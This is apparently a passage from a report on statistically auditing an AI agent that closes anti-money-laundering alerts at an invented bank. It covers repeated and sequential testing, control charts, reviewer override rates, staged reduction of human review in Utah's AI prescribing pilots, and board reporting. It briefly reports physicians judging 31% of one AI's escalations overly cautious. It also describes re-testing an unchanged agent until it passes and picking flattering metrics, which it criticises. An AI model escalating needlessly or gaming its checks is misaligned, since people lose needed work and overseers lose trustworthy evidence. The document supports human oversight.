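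A repair also needs checking months later. According to Berkovic, FinCEN issued an order against UBS Financial Services in 2018 over substantially the same defect that led to the firm's 2026 penalty. The invented bank could run the same log search every week, at almost no cost, to check that its repair has held.

### Testing until the agent passes

An agent that fails a test will usually get another. If the bank requires 59 files with no errors, an agent with a 5% error rate passes about 5% of the time. If the bank allows three attempts, each with a fresh random sample, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten attempts, the chance is 40%.

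Retesting is legitimate after a real repair, because the repaired agent is a different process, but not when the agent is unchanged and the team is hoping for a better sample. If the bank wants to allow three attempts and keep the total risk at 5%, each attempt needs 80 clean files instead of 59. The team should also report every attempt. Three errors in the first sample, two in the second and none in the third make five errors in 177 files, so the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

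Repeated testing can also produce false alarms. If a sound agent has a 5% chance of failing each weekly test, it has a 49% chance of failing at least once in a 13-week quarter.

A sequential test lets the team check the result after every file without increasing these risks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. The team chooses an acceptable error rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each file:

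- by p₁ ÷ p₀ if the closure was wrong
- by (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀) if it was right

For a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the agent fails when the score reaches 19 and passes when it drops to 1/19. With p₀ at 0.2% and p₁ at 1%, each wrong closure multiplies the score by 5 and each sound one by about 0.992. The agent passes after 366 clean files, and each error adds about 200 files to that total. It fails if reviewers find two errors in the first 36 files, three in the first 237 or four in the first 438.

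If reviewers make no mistakes, this test takes about 570 files on average when the true rate is 0.2% and about 400 when it is 1%. A fixed-size sample with the same risks of error needs about 910. The test can run much longer if the true rate lies between 0.2% and 1%, so the team should set a maximum beforehand. The team also has to draw the files at random from one version of the agent.

### Watching for a change

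A quarterly test can come too late if the agent gets worse in the second week. Small weekly samples help when the decline is severe. If 4% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and the chance rises to 87% with two weekly samples and 95% with three. But 4% is 20 times the invented bank's usual error rate and would mean more than 600 wrong closures a week.

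A control chart shows each week's result against a limit that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. The usual upper limit is:

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of files read that week. If p is 0.2% and n is 300, the limit is about 0.97%, so three errors trigger an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, also includes results from earlier weeks, so several slightly bad weeks can trigger an alarm. In one version for 300 files, the team adds the week's errors to a running total, subtracts 1.5, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The alarm is triggered when the total reaches 2. Four consecutive weeks with two errors each would trigger it, though none of them would cross the ordinary chart's limit.

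| Weekly rule | Average time between false alarms at 0.2% | Average time to an alarm at 1% | Wrong closures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error in 25 files | 20 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 690 |
| Three or more errors in 300 files | 43 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 270 |
| CUSUM on 300 files | 130 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 330 |

The CUSUM is slightly slower than the ordinary chart here but has far fewer false alarms. Both take 100 hours of reading a week, compared with about eight hours for the smaller sample. The team should plot only errors that a second reviewer has confirmed, because reviewers who wrongly fault 1% of sound closures would record about three false errors in every 300 files, enough to set off an alarm on the ordinary chart more than half the time.

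The team can respond to a known change before it shows up on a chart. When the bank installs a new model or prompt, the team can hold the first day's 2,200 closures until people have read a random sample of 149. If all 149 are right, the new version's error rate is probably below 2%. It could still be 1%, five times the previous 0.2%, so the team still needs larger samples in the following weeks.

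After a change in data, the team should first check that the agent receives the new records in full. The scoring guide should give the date of each policy change. If the bank narrows the permitted gap between cash deposits and documented income from 30% to 10% on 1 September, an August closure with a 20% gap was correct when the agent made it. The bank may want to reopen it anyway, but should not count it as an agent error.

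### What overrides can reveal

When people have to approve an agent's recommendations, the bank can count how often these reviewers override the agent. Berkovic says a high rate may mean that the agent is badly calibrated, while a rate near zero may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking. The Financial Stability Board's paper also recommends investigating both patterns.

Whether an override rate is too low depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 500 of the invented bank's high-risk closures, of which 3% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors should override about ten, so zero overrides would be very unlikely. If the same reviewer checks 500 ordinary closures, of which about 0.05% are wrong, the chance of zero overrides is more than 80%. Planting files with known errors among the ordinary closures can show whether the reviewer is paying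 attention.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. Only 3,600 of the agent's 18,000 escalations were justified, so investigators should reject about 80% of them. An investigator who rejects 10% may be deferring to the agent. If one investigator rejects 95% while colleagues reject 80%, the team should check that investigator's files for missed suspicious activity before it adjusts the agent.

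The Financial Stability Board's paper suggests using override patterns to improve the system, but adjusting the agent only to reduce overrides will make it steadily more lenient. Investigators see the agent's escalations and almost none of its closures, so nearly all their corrections will lead it to escalate less. The bank needs to balance these corrections with wrong closures found in its random samples.

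### Reducing checks in steps

A bank may begin by having a person approve every decision a new agent makes, and will want to relax this as evidence builds up. Utah is taking a similar approach in medicine, with a one-year pilot begun in October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reported three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser instead says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

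If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits are useful for common mistakes, but a serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 cases. Early patients are also not a random sample of later ones, and a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept a mistake. If the weekly sample has only 25 cases, it will usually miss an error rate of 1%.

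Utah's earlier pilot, with Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) provides for physicians to review 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and another 1,000 patients' afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Its benchmarks include how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark for that rate. A bank would do better to require both a set number of reviewed cases and a passing result before relaxing its checks, and to state what would bring back the stricter ones.

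The first results illustrate why the pass mark matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either the first or a second physician counts. But the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A company that could choose between the two measures after seeing the results would have an incentive to pick the higher one.

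Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier cases will be weaker evidence about the new version, and the count of reviewed patients should restart.

The state has taken smaller steps than stopping the pilot. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, lists the removal of one drug from the programme and the start of an outside evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic itself analysed cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions.

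Reviewing decisions afterwards protects the individual patient much less than reviewing them beforehand. Under a draft Utah law described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" means a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. A bank can usually reopen a wrongly closed alert, but by then the money may be gone.

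### What to tell the board

A board needs enough detail to see what the sample covered and how wrong the estimate could be. For the invented bank, a short report could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | The 200,000 alerts that the agent closed between July and September, under one model version and one set of instructions |
| Exclusions | 1,800 closures by a backup rule, 9,000 by people, 150 alerts lost in a transfer, and all activity that raised no alert |
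| Design | 2,630 closures drawn at random after the quarter ended; reviewers decided each case before seeing the agent's decision; this was the only test |
| Rule set in advance | Pass with four or fewer confirmed wrong closures |
| Errors found | Four; no files had missing evidence |
| Estimate | About 430 wrong closures in the quarter, and probably no more than 990 |
| Main uncertainty | Reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors; if their true catch rate is 60%, the upper limit is about 1,160, which exceeds the tolerable 1,000 |
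| Errors found by searching | 45 from the look-back, which the estimate does not use |
| Action | The bank has repaired the search for earlier alerts and will check it weekly; investigators are working on the reopened cases |

The agent passed narrowly, and the board can see that the result depends on how good the reviewers are. The board might reasonably pay for more planted files or a larger sample next quarter. If the previous quarter's sample contained two errors and this one contained four, the team should not report that mistakes have doubled, because chance could easily explain the difference.
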